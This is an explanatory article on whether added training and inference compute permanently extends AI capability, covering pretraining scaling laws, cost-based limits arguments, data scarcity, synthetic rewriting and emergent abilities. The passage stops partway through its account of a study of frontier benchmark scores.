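# Does Added Compute Permanently Extend What AI Systems Can Do?

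## What would it mean for compute to move the boundary of AI ability permanently?

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run an AI system. It is usually measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, such as a single multiplication. The training compute of leading systems doubled about every six months over the decade to 2024, as the economist Anton Korinek reported in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024). Chip efficiency doubled only about every two years, so spending on compute had to almost triple each year to sustain that growth. The largest cloud companies now commit hundreds of billions of dollars a year to capital spending, according to Fortune (2026).

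AI systems have become far more capable over the same period, but people disagree about what the spending on compute has achieved. It may have permanently extended what AI can do. Or the gains may level off, cost the same again with every use, or soon spread to rivals who spent less.

### How developers spend compute

A language model starts with pretraining, in which a neural network (a program with up to hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters) learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of writing. The result is a base model, and everything developers do to it afterwards is post-training. This includes instruction tuning, where the model learns from examples of requests and good answers, and reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. The second International AI Safety Report,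 as quoted in the blog post *AI Safety* (2026), attributes a growing part of recent improvement to techniques that developers apply after the initial training.

Once training ends, a model's parameters normally stay fixed, and each use of the model requires inference compute. A model can use more of this compute by writing out longer reasoning before it answers, or by making several attempts. Korinek singled out OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, as one that used substantial inference compute.

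Researchers usually track ability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems all score so high that their scores no longer show which is better.

### Where the boundary lies

The boundary of a system's ability is the set of tasks it can do at a stated reliability and cost. Unless both are specified, the question "can AI do this?" has no definite answer. For the field as a whole, the boundary is the best performance anyone can get on a task from a given amount of compute with the methods available at the time.

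METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a system's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the system completes at a chosen success rate. For GPT-5, a model OpenAI released in August 2025, the horizon at a 50% success rate was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also breaks down GPT-5's results on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded in every run on roughly a third of these tasks, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The share of these tasks it can do is therefore about a third if a user needs success every time, and about two thirds if occasional success is enough.

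The answer also depends on how much inference compute is used. Suppose GPT-5 solves one of the variable tasks half the time, its attempts are independent, and an automatic test confirms when one has worked. Four attempts take four times the inference compute of one and raise the chance of at least one success from 50% to 1 − (1/2)⁴, or about 94%. Researchers call the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts pass@k. Someone who needs 90% reliability could use the model for this task with four attempts but not with one, although the model is the same. On the tasks where it failed every time, four attempts would probably help very little.

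Under this definition, a system can move the boundary outward by failing less often at what it could already sometimes do, even if it acquires no new kind of skill. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper behind METR's measure, greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes seem to have driven most of the rise in time horizons, along with better reasoning and tool use.

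The boundary is also uneven. Systems that excel in complex contexts can fail at counting objects, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. Its measured position depends partly on the tasks in the test. When METR moved to a new set of tasks in January 2026, its estimates for 14 models shifted somewhat, though most of the new values fell within the old margins of error, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

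### Three senses of "permanent"

"Permanent" can mean at least three things. *Persistence* means that an ability, once reached, stays available. *Continuation* means that more compute keeps adding abilities. A *lasting lead* means that whoever uses more compute stays ahead of those who use less. People who argue about whether scaling "lasts" often mean different things, and evidence for one of these may not be evidence for another.

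Take a model whose training has run its course, so that doubling the compute would add nothing to its score. Continuation has failed for that model. Persistence has not, because the parameters are a file, and a copy of the file will solve the same tasks next year. (An ability that needs heavy inference compute at every use is a less comfortable case, since it stays available only to those who go on paying.)

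The boundary of AI ability can also move permanently without giving any one developer a lasting lead. When OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, it was the largest neural network anyone had trained, by more than a factor of ten. Within about two years, several other organisations had built models of the same kind. The general boundary had moved outward and stayed there, but OpenAI was no longer alone at that level. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay by Gwern, quotes a remark by the mathematician Norbert Wiener that helps explain why others followed. Wiener thought the most valuable secret about the atomic bomb was that it could be built. He wrote that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is already about halfway to finding it.

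Conversely, a single developer might keep its lead for years while the boundary did not move, if no other developer could afford to reach it.

### The scaling view

The classic argument that added compute will keep improving AI is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. He concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation are ultimately the most effective by a large margin, mainly because the cost of a unit of computation keeps falling exponentially. Researchers tend to plan as if their compute will never grow, so they build human knowledge into their systems instead.

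Sutton's evidence is a series of defeats for systems built on human knowledge. Many computer-chess researchers had tried to encode an understanding of the game, but in 1997 a program using massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Some twenty years later, Go programs succeeded by combining search at scale with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems full of knowledge about words and the vocal tract. Neural networks similarly displaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes in computer vision. Sutton concluded that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, but that its benefits later level off and it even gets in the way. The breakthrough, he argued, comes from scaling up search and learning, the two methods he thought could scale without an evident limit.

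GPT-3 looked like a test of this idea. It had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2. Although it was trained only to predict text, it could learn a new task, such as unscrambling anagrams, from a few examples in its prompt. Gwern had expected the returns to size to be flattening by about 100 billion parameters, but they were not. The strong form of his scaling hypothesis is that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks and more sophisticated behaviour will follow. He also described a weak form, which he attributed to the AI lab DeepMind, in which scale matters but researchers must still invent the right algorithms piece by piece.

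The strong form is much more precise about prediction error than about abilities. *The Scaling Hypothesis* projected from the published trend that a thousand times more compute would cut GPT-3's error on the standard measure from about 1.73 to about 1.24. Gwern said he didn't know what such a model would be able to do.

Some prominent people still hold this view. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that his hypothesis had not changed since 2017, when he named it "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". The name slightly overstates the role of compute. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a summary of the interview, lists seven things he thinks matter, including the amount and quality of data.

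### The limits view

The opposing case is mostly about price. In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) examined 1,058 research papers on image classification, object detection, question answering, translation and the recognition of names in text. They agreed with Sutton that compute had been central to progress, and then considered what further progress would cost.

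The theoretical argument is that a model's error falls at best with the square root of the number of training examples, so halving the error takes at least four times the data. In the large networks the argument covers, the number of parameters has to grow along with the data. Training compute scales with the product of the two, so halving the error takes at least 4 × 4 = 16 times the compute. In general, compute grows at least as the fourth power of performance.

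In practice things looked worse. For ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs, they estimated that compute grew as the ninth power of the factor by which error fell, so halving the error would take 2⁹, or 512, times the compute. That estimate was based on the operations a network needs for a single pass. An estimate based on the hardware used in training put the power at about 14. They projected that cutting the error rate from the 11.5% of the time to 5% would take about 100,000 times more computing and cost on the order of $100 billion. They projected that reaching 1% would cost $10²⁰, roughly a million times the yearly output of the world economy.

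Thompson and colleagues did not expect anyone to pay such sums. They concluded that deep learning "in its current form" would run into its limits, and that researchers would have to find methods that need less compute. Their estimates are uncertain, since a different curve fitted the data about equally well and put the 5% target at ten trillion times more computing instead of 100,000 times. Despite that uncertainty, their claim that each equal improvement takes more computing than the last still holds.

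The two sides agree on a good deal, and part of their disagreement concerns Sutton's premise that computation keeps getting cheaper. The premise is correct, but Thompson and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2019 the compute in leading systems grew about tenfold a year, while the move to graphics chips improved performance by only about 35 times in total. Much of the remaining growth came from running more machines for longer, which costs proportionally more. Even Amodei, who believes in scaling, told the same podcast that a slight miscalculation in spending could sink Anthropic, Fortune reported.

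Another doubt is about design more than cost. The researchers Yann LeCun and Ilya Sutskever think scaling up present systems will not be enough, although the Transformer article *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* finds little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working.

The scaling and limits views lead to different expectations:

| | Scaling view | Limits view |
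|---|---|---|
| What it predicts | Prediction error keeps falling smoothly as compute grows. New abilities appear without new design. General methods overtake specialised ones. | Each equal gain costs a larger multiple of compute. Spending outruns the fall in hardware prices. Progress slows unless researchers find cheaper methods. |
| What would count against it | Error stops falling although data and compute are ample. Error falls but abilities do not follow. The data required exceed what exists. Hand-designed systems retake the lead and hold it. | Old methods go on delivering large gains for years at a price that developers can recover. The compute needed for each further gain stops growing. |

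Some evidence can be read as supporting either view. Supporters of the limits view can describe the shift towards post-training as a forced search for better methods, while supporters of the scaling view can describe it as another way to use compute. Both sides can also explain away contrary evidence, scaling supporters by saying that nobody has used enough compute yet, and limits supporters by crediting any advance to a change of method. Gwern admitted as much about his own side, writing that he had never found the argument for pretraining convincing until the results came in.

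### Why early results can mislead

Many disputes about ceilings come down to reading a curve from its first few points. A common formula for a score R that rises with compute C and then levels off is

R(C) = A / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)

Here A is the asymptote, the ceiling that the score approaches but never passes. Cmid is the amount of compute at which the score reaches half of A, and B sets how steeply the score climbs. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) fits reinforcement learning runs with a version of this curve that includes a term for the starting score. The curve describes one recipe, meaning one combination of method, model and data.

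Two hypothetical recipes both have B = 1. Recipe 1 has a ceiling of 0.5 and a Cmid of 1, while Recipe 2 has a ceiling of 0.8 and a Cmid of 4.

| Compute C | Recipe 1 (A = 0.5) | Recipe 2 (A = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.495 | 0.769 |

A developer limited to C = 1 would see recipe 1 score over 50% higher than recipe 2 and might well abandon recipe 2, which has the higher ceiling. More measurements at low compute would not help much. When C is far below Cmid, the formula with B = 1 reduces to about A × C / Cmid, which is 0.5C for recipe 1 and 0.2C for recipe 2. Developers can therefore use early scores to estimate the ratio of A to Cmid, but can learn very little about A itself. A third recipe with a ceiling of 0.25 and a Cmid of 0.5 would at first score almost the same as recipe 1, but its ceiling would be half as high. METR gives a similar reason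 for not fitting a levelling-off curve to its time horizons: with data from only the rising part, small differences in the data produce very different ceilings.

Such crossings occur. When Khatri and colleagues let a model write up to 32,000 tokens (word fragments) instead of 14,000 during training, its performance improved more slowly at first but ended higher. Larger batches of training problems had the same effect. Thompson and colleagues found a crossing in a simulation where only ten of 1,000 possible factors mattered. One model could use only ten factors picked by an expert, nine of them correct. It did better with little data but then stopped improving. Another model could use all 1,000 factors, with a penalty for using too many, and it overtook the first as the data grew. This result reproduces Sutton's pattern on a small scale, and it comes from researchers who warn about the cost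 of added compute.

A flat curve is therefore evidence about the recipe that produced it. Whether the general boundary keeps moving depends on whether someone has another recipe with a higher ceiling and can pay for enough compute to get past the range where it scores worse. In the example, that range ends at C = 4, so a developer who compared scores only below C = 4 would never see recipe 2 score higher.

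## Do the scaling laws of pretraining predict a ceiling?

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predicts how a model's error changes as developers add parameters, data or compute. In pretraining, the error is the *loss*, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token in a test text. A loss of 2 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of e⁻², or about 14%. A lower loss is better, so a ceiling on performance appears in these laws as a minimum loss.

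The most widely used law does include a floor on prediction error, but that floor applies to one kind of text, and nobody knows very precisely where it is. A model close to the floor could still be gaining abilities.

### How researchers measure the curve

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained Transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Loss plotted against compute on logarithmic axes was a nearly straight line, which indicates a power law. When compute (C) was used as efficiently as possible, loss fell in proportion to C^−0.050. The trend held over eight orders of magnitude of compute, and the shape of the network hardly affected it.

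A straight line of this kind has no floor, but Kaplan and colleagues knew that the loss had to flatten somewhere, because most sentences can continue in more than one way and even a perfect predictor would have some loss. They guessed that this would happen at around 9 × 10²³ operations and a loss of 1.7 nats, where the loss one formula predicted from compute fell below the minimum another allowed for the amount of training data. They conjectured that a model at this point would have extracted all the reliable information in text, but warned that the numbers could be off by a factor of ten either way. Training GPT-4 later took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, more than twenty times as many, and the model was still a clear improvement on GPT-3.

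The conflict arose because Kaplan and colleagues underestimated how much training text should grow with compute. They had concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times more text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. In one of their three methods, they fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes at each budget, giving smaller models more text, and noted which size reached the lowest loss. They found that the best model size and the best amount of text grew at about the same rate, roughly 3.2 times each for ten times the compute.

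Part of the explanation is that Kaplan and colleagues used the same learning-rate schedule (the plan for how strongly each training step adjusts the parameters) for runs of every length, which made short runs look worse than they needed to be. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reviews later work that also attributes the difference to how they counted parameters and compute, and it confirms the advice of Hoffmann and colleagues. If text grows as the square root of compute (C), Kaplan's own exponent for data (0.095) implies that the loss falls as C^−0.048, almost parallel to the compute trend of C^−0.050, and the predicted limit near 10²⁴ operations disappears.

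Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice with a model called Chinchilla. It had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, for about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on nearly every task. They summed up their results in a formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
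- E is the irreducible loss, which would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text. It should correspond to the unpredictability of the text itself.
- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from having a model of limited size.
- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from limited training.

The published values of the fitted constants A, B, α and β were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original results from the colours of the dots in a published chart. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding had added to the error. Their corrected values are E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366.

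### What each halving costs

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so compute C is roughly 6 × N × D. With C fixed, a bigger model means less text. At the best balance the model term and the data term shrink at the same rate, and their sum, the *reducible* loss, falls as

C^(−αβ/(α+β))

With the corrected values the exponent is 0.348 × 0.366 / 0.714, or about 0.178. Halving the reducible loss therefore takes 2^(1/0.178) times the compute, which is about 49 times. (The uncorrected values give about 88 times.) Starting from Chinchilla, the formula gives:

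| Training compute (FLOP) | Training tokens | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ (Chinchilla) | 1.4 trillion | 0.157 | 1.974 |
| 2.9 × 10²⁵ | 9.3 trillion | 0.078 | 1.896 |
| 1.4 × 10²⁷ | 62 trillion | 0.039 | 1.856 |
| 6.8 × 10²⁸ | 410 trillion | 0.020 | 1.837 |

Each row uses 49 times as much compute as the one above it and removes half as much loss. Extra compute still helps in every row, so continuation never strictly fails, but the reduction in loss becomes very small relative to the compute used.

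The floor in this calculation, E, is an uncertain estimate. Hoffmann and colleagues put it at 1.69. Besiroglu and colleagues got 1.82, or 1.89 when they included five outlier runs that they had otherwise left out. These differences are large relative to Chinchilla's remaining distance from the floor, which is 0.23 by the original formula, 0.16 by the corrected one and 0.12 with the five outliers included. Estimates from the same data therefore differ by nearly a factor of two on how far pretraining could still lower the loss.

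Even the shape of the formula is open to revision. *Skaling* (2026) combines Chinchilla-style exponents with a Kaplan-style link between model size and data, and in most cases it predicts runs outside the fitted range more accurately than the standard form. The textbook-like *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends treating any scaling law as a local empirical model, because the slope can differ between experimental regimes. That seems right, especially for E, which is by definition the part of the curve that no one has reached.

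### Ord's scaling paradox

In January 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that these returns look poor. With Kaplan's exponent of 0.050, halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute. Ord defined accuracy as one divided by the loss, so compute has to grow as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists seldom consider a problem tractable when the resources it needs grow much faster than the third power. For image recognition, Thompson and colleagues estimated a much lower power than Ord's, the ninth.

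Yet people such as Dario Amodei and Ilya Sutskever took the same laws as a reason to spend heavily, and the models that followed were strikingly better. This is the scaling paradox. GPT-3 used about 70 times the compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times the compute of GPT-3. Ord noted that people in most fields would expect a visible improvement from 70 times the resources, and would say that a method needing such a multiple every time scales badly. In his view, better algorithms don't solve this problem, because they divide the compute required by some constant but don't slow its growth.

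Ord's explanation is economic. In 2020 AI training was cheap enough that developers could multiply their spending by thousands before they ran out of money, and the possible reward was enormous. Revenue might also rise much faster than accuracy. He took the inefficiency as a hint that better approaches exist, since people become intelligent without reading the whole internet.

The arithmetic is correct, but the 20th power depends heavily on how improvement is measured. The corrected law has a floor of 1.82, so no amount of compute could double Chinchilla's accuracy in Ord's sense, which would require a loss of 0.99. If accuracy is measured by the loss above the floor instead, the compute required grows as roughly the 5.6th power of the improvement. Despite the different exponents, the corrected curve has the same slope as Kaplan and colleagues' straight line at about 10²⁰ operations, which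 is within the range they tested. Above that, the curve becomes flatter than the line. Neither exponent measures how much more a model can do.

This is where most defenders of scaling would reply that small changes in loss can carry large changes in ability. Chinchilla and Gopher offer a fairly clean example. By the corrected formula their losses differ by about 0.026 nats, just over 1%. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Gopher scored 60.0% and Chinchilla 67.6%. (Hoffmann and colleagues had also changed the optimiser and a few other details, so the loss predicted from size and data may not account for the entire gap.)

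A small difference in loss can matter partly because loss is an average per token, and a text has many tokens. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) gives a formula for how much text an ideal observer needs to tell, with 95% confidence, which of two models predicts it better. For a gap of 0.026 nats, the observer needs about 100 tokens, or a paragraph. The paper uses the formula to make a pessimistic point, since the amount of text needed doubles whenever the gap halves.

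The reply answers only half of Ord's argument. It gives a reason to think developers gained a lot from their 70-fold increases, but it doesn't address how large those increases were. It also needs an explanation of how ability and loss are connected.

### Skills that grow rarer

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that what a model learns comes in indivisible pieces, called quanta. A quantum could be a fact or the ability to continue a numbered list, and a model either has it or lacks it. Some quanta help predict many tokens and others very few, and a well-trained model learns the most useful ones first.

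Suppose that the quantum ranked k in usefulness helps with a share of tokens proportional to k^−(α+1), and that learning it lowers the loss on those tokens from b to a. A model with the first n quanta has a loss of a on the tokens they cover and b on all the others. The share of tokens not yet covered shrinks roughly as n^−α. The average loss is therefore

L = a + constant × n^−α

The loss follows a power law with a floor, even though the model learns each skill, or quantum, all at once. If each quantum takes up a fixed number of parameters, the number learned, n, grows in proportion to model size N, and the reducible loss falls as N^−α.

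Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task of 500 puzzles to see whether this can happen. In each puzzle, a network had to determine whether a particular set of three bits in a string of 100 contained an odd or an even number of ones. Some puzzles came up far more often than others, following a power law. As the networks and datasets grew, overall loss fell smoothly, but on each puzzle the networks went from failure to success fairly abruptly. They learned the common puzzles before the rare ones.

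If language works this way, added compute keeps adding skills at a steady rate per parameter, but the loss falls slowly because the new skills are rarely needed. The measured α for Pythia, a family of openly published language models, is about 0.083. At that value, the skill ranked 10,000 is useful only about a twelfth as often as the skill ranked 1,000. A model ten times larger would have ten times as many skills, but its reducible loss would be only 17% lower. Halving that loss would take about 4,200 times as many skills.

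Skills that rarely appear in the training text can still be valuable. Correct mathematical proofs make up very little of the web, but people will pay for a model that can write them. The theory suggests that pretraining on general text is a slow way to learn such skills, since the model has to learn many skills that are more common first. Changing the training text would change the order in which the model learns them. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation of their own forecast of shrinking gaps, which assumes that models keep learning the same fixed distribution of human text. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data could make that assumption false.

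The evidence from real language models is much weaker than the evidence from the puzzles. Michaud and colleagues grouped 10,000 tokens by how training on each one would adjust a small Pythia model, assuming that tokens which need the same skill would produce similar adjustments. Many groups made sense, such as one that contained cases of counting upwards. The group sizes fell off with a slope of about −1.24, while the theory predicted −1.08, and the researchers estimated the measurement's uncertainty at 0.2 or more. On most tokens the loss improved gradually over several model sizes, which fits the theory only if most tokens depend on many quanta together. Michaud and colleagues concede that a smooth process might be the simpler explanation.

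The corrected Chinchilla fit also conflicts with the quantization model. If α is the exponent for parameters, the model predicts that the exponent for data is α/(α+1), which is always smaller. A parameter exponent of 0.348 gives a data exponent of 0.26, but Besiroglu and colleagues found 0.366, with a standard error of 0.02. The derivation must therefore be wrong somewhere, at least in how it treats data. This leaves the weaker claim, demonstrated on the puzzles, that a smooth, flattening average can contain a long series of separate advances.

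### When the text runs out

The table of halvings assumed that developers can always find more text. According to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025), web text grows by about 3% a year, while pretraining compute grows fourfold. If text stops growing, the term B/D^β stops shrinking and in effect becomes part of the floor on the loss. With Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, that term is 0.075, so the loss could not go below 1.89 however large the model. With unlimited text, the floor would be 1.82.

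The obvious remedy is to train on the same text several times. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) extended the Chinchilla formula so that each repetition of a token counts for less than the one before. It found meaningful gains up to about 16 passes through the data, after which returns shrank extremely fast. Some models did worse than the formula predicted. With 44 passes, for example, the loss began to rise midway through training.

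Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss could go if compute were unlimited but text were limited to 200 million tokens. The usual methods soon reached a limit, because adding either passes over the text or parameters eventually led to overfitting, where a model memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting new text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

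They then changed the method. Weight decay is a standard setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training and so discourages memorising. For the largest models the best value turned out to be over 30 times the customary one. With that change the loss fell steadily as models grew, and Kim and colleagues could fit a curve and read off its limit. Next they trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, which is known as ensembling. Each change lowered the limit:

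| Method, with 200 million tokens | Estimated lowest loss | Tokens the usual method would need to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Usual method | 3.75 | 200 million |
| Strong weight decay, ever larger model | 3.43 | about 460 million |
| Strong weight decay and ensembling, ever larger and more numerous models | 3.17 | about 1 billion |

As in the earlier example with two recipes, 3.75 was only the limit of one recipe. The two lower values are extrapolations to infinitely large models, but an actual ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each matched the usual method trained on 3.75 times as much text. Kim and colleagues also had eight models generate text, then trained a single model of 300 million parameters on a mixture of that text and the original. It kept 83% of the benefit of ensembling, so most of the gain from the extra training compute persisted in a small model that takes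 little compute to run.

Such methods appear to reduce the number of tokens needed to reach a given loss by a constant factor, without lowering the loss that would remain with unlimited text. When Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens, the best losses for all three methods fell at nearly the same rate as text increased, towards similar final values of between 1.89 and 1.96. A fivefold improvement is still useful because halving the reducible loss takes about 6.6 times as many tokens, so it would cover most of one row in the table of halvings. It is unknown whether the improvement would hold for trillions of tokens, as the largest dataset in these experiments was nearly a thousand times smaller than Chinchilla's.

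*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) measures how many fresh tokens repeated and paraphrased text is worth, using models of 14 million to 600 million parameters. The value of the extra text levelled off as more was added, and it levelled off sooner and lower for larger models. For a model with 600 million parameters trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the paper's formula implies that endless repetition is worth at most as much as adding fresh text about four times the size of the original dataset. For a model of Chinchilla's size, the limit falls to about 0.6 times. That second figure is an extrapolation, since Chinchilla is more than a hundred times larger than the largest model tested. The paper also did not test ensembles. If the trend holds, the developers with the most compute would gain the least from reusing text.

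### Making new text with compute

Developers can also use compute for *synthetic rewriting*, in which a language model turns an existing document into new training text, such as a tutorial, a table or a list of questions and answers. It is not obvious why this should help when the rewriting model has learned from the same documents. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) compares it to cropping or flipping photographs when training an image model, which introduces no new objects but makes memorising harder.

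Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, tested the idea with only five billion tokens of natural text. The rewriting model was the same size as the model being trained and had itself been trained only on those tokens. When a three-billion-parameter model was trained on the natural text alone, its loss rose after three passes. Adding rewrites improved results at every compute budget, and the best share of rewrites grew with the budget. The new models also outperformed the models that had done the rewriting.

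In another experiment, natural text was plentiful and SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, produced the rewrites. Roberts and colleagues counted the compute used for rewriting as part of the total budget. They estimated that the best share of rewrites was under 10% at 3 × 10¹⁸ operations and 32% at 10²². A run at the larger budget, 33 times beyond the fitted range, came within 1.1% of the predicted loss. The model from this run predicted text better than SmolLM2 on 10 of 16 sources, and its training used about a tenth as much compute.

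Unlike Chinchilla's formula, theirs lets the irreducible loss E vary with the share of rewrites, because E reflects how closely the training text resembles the test text. At 10²² operations, training on rewrites alone instead of natural text alone cut the error on mathematics from 1.33 to 0.80 bits per byte, and on computer code from 1.04 to 0.53. Much of that gain probably came from SmolLM2's own training data, which included better mathematics and code than the natural text did. Even so, a developer can change the fitted E for a given kind of task by changing the training text, which is hard to reconcile with the view that E measures only the unpredictability of language.

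The two 2026 studies differ on whether rewriting will keep helping. Qin and colleagues expect paraphrases to be ineffective for models of seven billion parameters or more, while Roberts and colleagues find that larger budgets call for a larger share of rewrites. The difference may come from the rewriting model. Qin and colleagues used SmolLM2 throughout, while Roberts and colleagues, in their experiment with limited text, used a larger rewriting model when training a larger model. With limited text, neither team trained a model larger than three billion parameters.

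## Which abilities keep rising with training compute, and which level off?

Loss averages over everything in a text, so it can fall while scores rise sharply on one test and stay flat on another. In the largest study of open models, the best scores on knowledge tests rose with pretraining compute but barely differed between older and newer models trained with the same amount. The best scores on competition mathematics rose with newer models even at fixed compute, so pretraining compute was not the only thing limiting them. The evidence that some abilities have stopped rising is weaker.

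### From loss to test scores

If loss predicted test scores reliably, a developer could measure a few small models and work out what a large one would score. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, describe the best case with a formula:

y = a × exp(c × x) + b

Some forecasts predict a model's score on a task from its error on a sample of held-out text, using a curve with three constants fitted to smaller models. A re-examination of 46 tasks from an earlier study found that only 18 of them (39%) followed a smooth curve of this kind. On the other 28, scores were noisy, had no trend, went up and down, got worse with scale, or improved abruptly.

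The 61% are tasks on which performance wasn't predictable, including any on which scores suddenly shot up, so the figure doesn't show that 61% of abilities stop improving. A trend can also be missed because the range of models tested is too narrow. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group of models showed no trend because their losses were all similar, but the trend was visible in a group with a wider range of losses.

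How closely loss tracks test scores depends partly on the text researchers use to measure the loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two different web collections using HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage. The models followed the same curve when the researchers measured loss on web text, but one collection looked much better than the other when they measured it on computer code. Small details of a test also matter. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one study but improved smoothly in another that used a different number of answer choices.

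Loss is a better guide to ability when the training data stay the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that, with fixed pretraining data, loss corresponds to ability across changes in model size, architecture, and how the text is split into tokens. That fits the experiments with rewritten text, where changing the training text greatly lowered the error on mathematics and code.

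### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", tasks on which small models score about as well as chance but larger ones do well. Nobody could have predicted the improvement by extrapolating from the small models. If such jumps are common, scores that stay flat as models grow are poor evidence of a ceiling, because a jump may come just beyond the largest model tested.

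Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo objected in 2023 that the suddenness comes partly from the scoring, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recounts. Many tests give no credit for a nearly correct answer. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, all ten must be right, and the model has the same independent chance of getting each one right:

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of a fully correct answer |
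|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model whose per-token accuracy rises from 50% to 70% has improved a lot, but its test score barely rises above zero. A test that gave partial credit would show steady progress.

Wei replied that the all-or-nothing score is often what matters in practice, since a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. He also argued that it is hard to know in advance which smooth measure will predict the score people care about.

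*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies in which average scores over many tasks were predictable but scores on single tasks were noisy. It also cites a finding that scores on many tasks still jump under smoother measures. One study it reviews concluded that researchers can't reliably forecast performance on a task until some model beats chance on it.

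The dispute therefore leaves open whether a particular score that is now flat will rise. It also makes the optimistic view hard to test. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) accept that evidence could refute the claim that error falls as a power law of compute, but argue that it could not refute the claim that new abilities will unexpectedly emerge, because that claim doesn't specify which abilities or when.

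### The best score at a given amount of compute

A different approach is to collect results from thousands of finished models and see how high the best ones score at each level of compute. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) do this in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They used about 5,000 existing results, mainly from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models whose parameters anyone can download. They also tested about 2,400 more models, released between April 2024 and March 2026. For each model, they recorded its scores and the pretraining compute of its base model.

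Zhang and colleagues estimated the 0.98 quantile of scores at each level of compute, which is the score that 98% of models with that much compute do not exceed. Their fitting method penalises the curve 49 times as heavily for each point it falls below a model's score as for each point it lies above one, which pushes the curve towards the top of the data. They didn't use the top score itself because one model can be misleading. A model built on Llama-3.2-1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 0.48 on a hard mathematics test, while the next best model with the same base scored 0.08. The top score also tends to rise just because more people submit models.

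The curve is a sigmoid, or S-shape:

q(z) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + βz))

- z is the base-10 logarithm of pretraining compute.
- y₀ is the score at very low compute.
- y₀ + L is the ceiling, which may be as high as a perfect score.
- a and β set where the curve rises and how steeply.

This is the levelling-off curve from the two-recipe example, with a starting score added. Under this formula the boundary can never fall and must eventually level off, so the shape alone is not evidence of a ceiling.

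To test whether compute predicts the best scores of later models, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard models into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the other three covering the quarters from July 2024 to March 2025. They fitted the boundary to one period and counted how many models from the next period scored above it. If the boundary had not changed, about 2% of those models should score above it.

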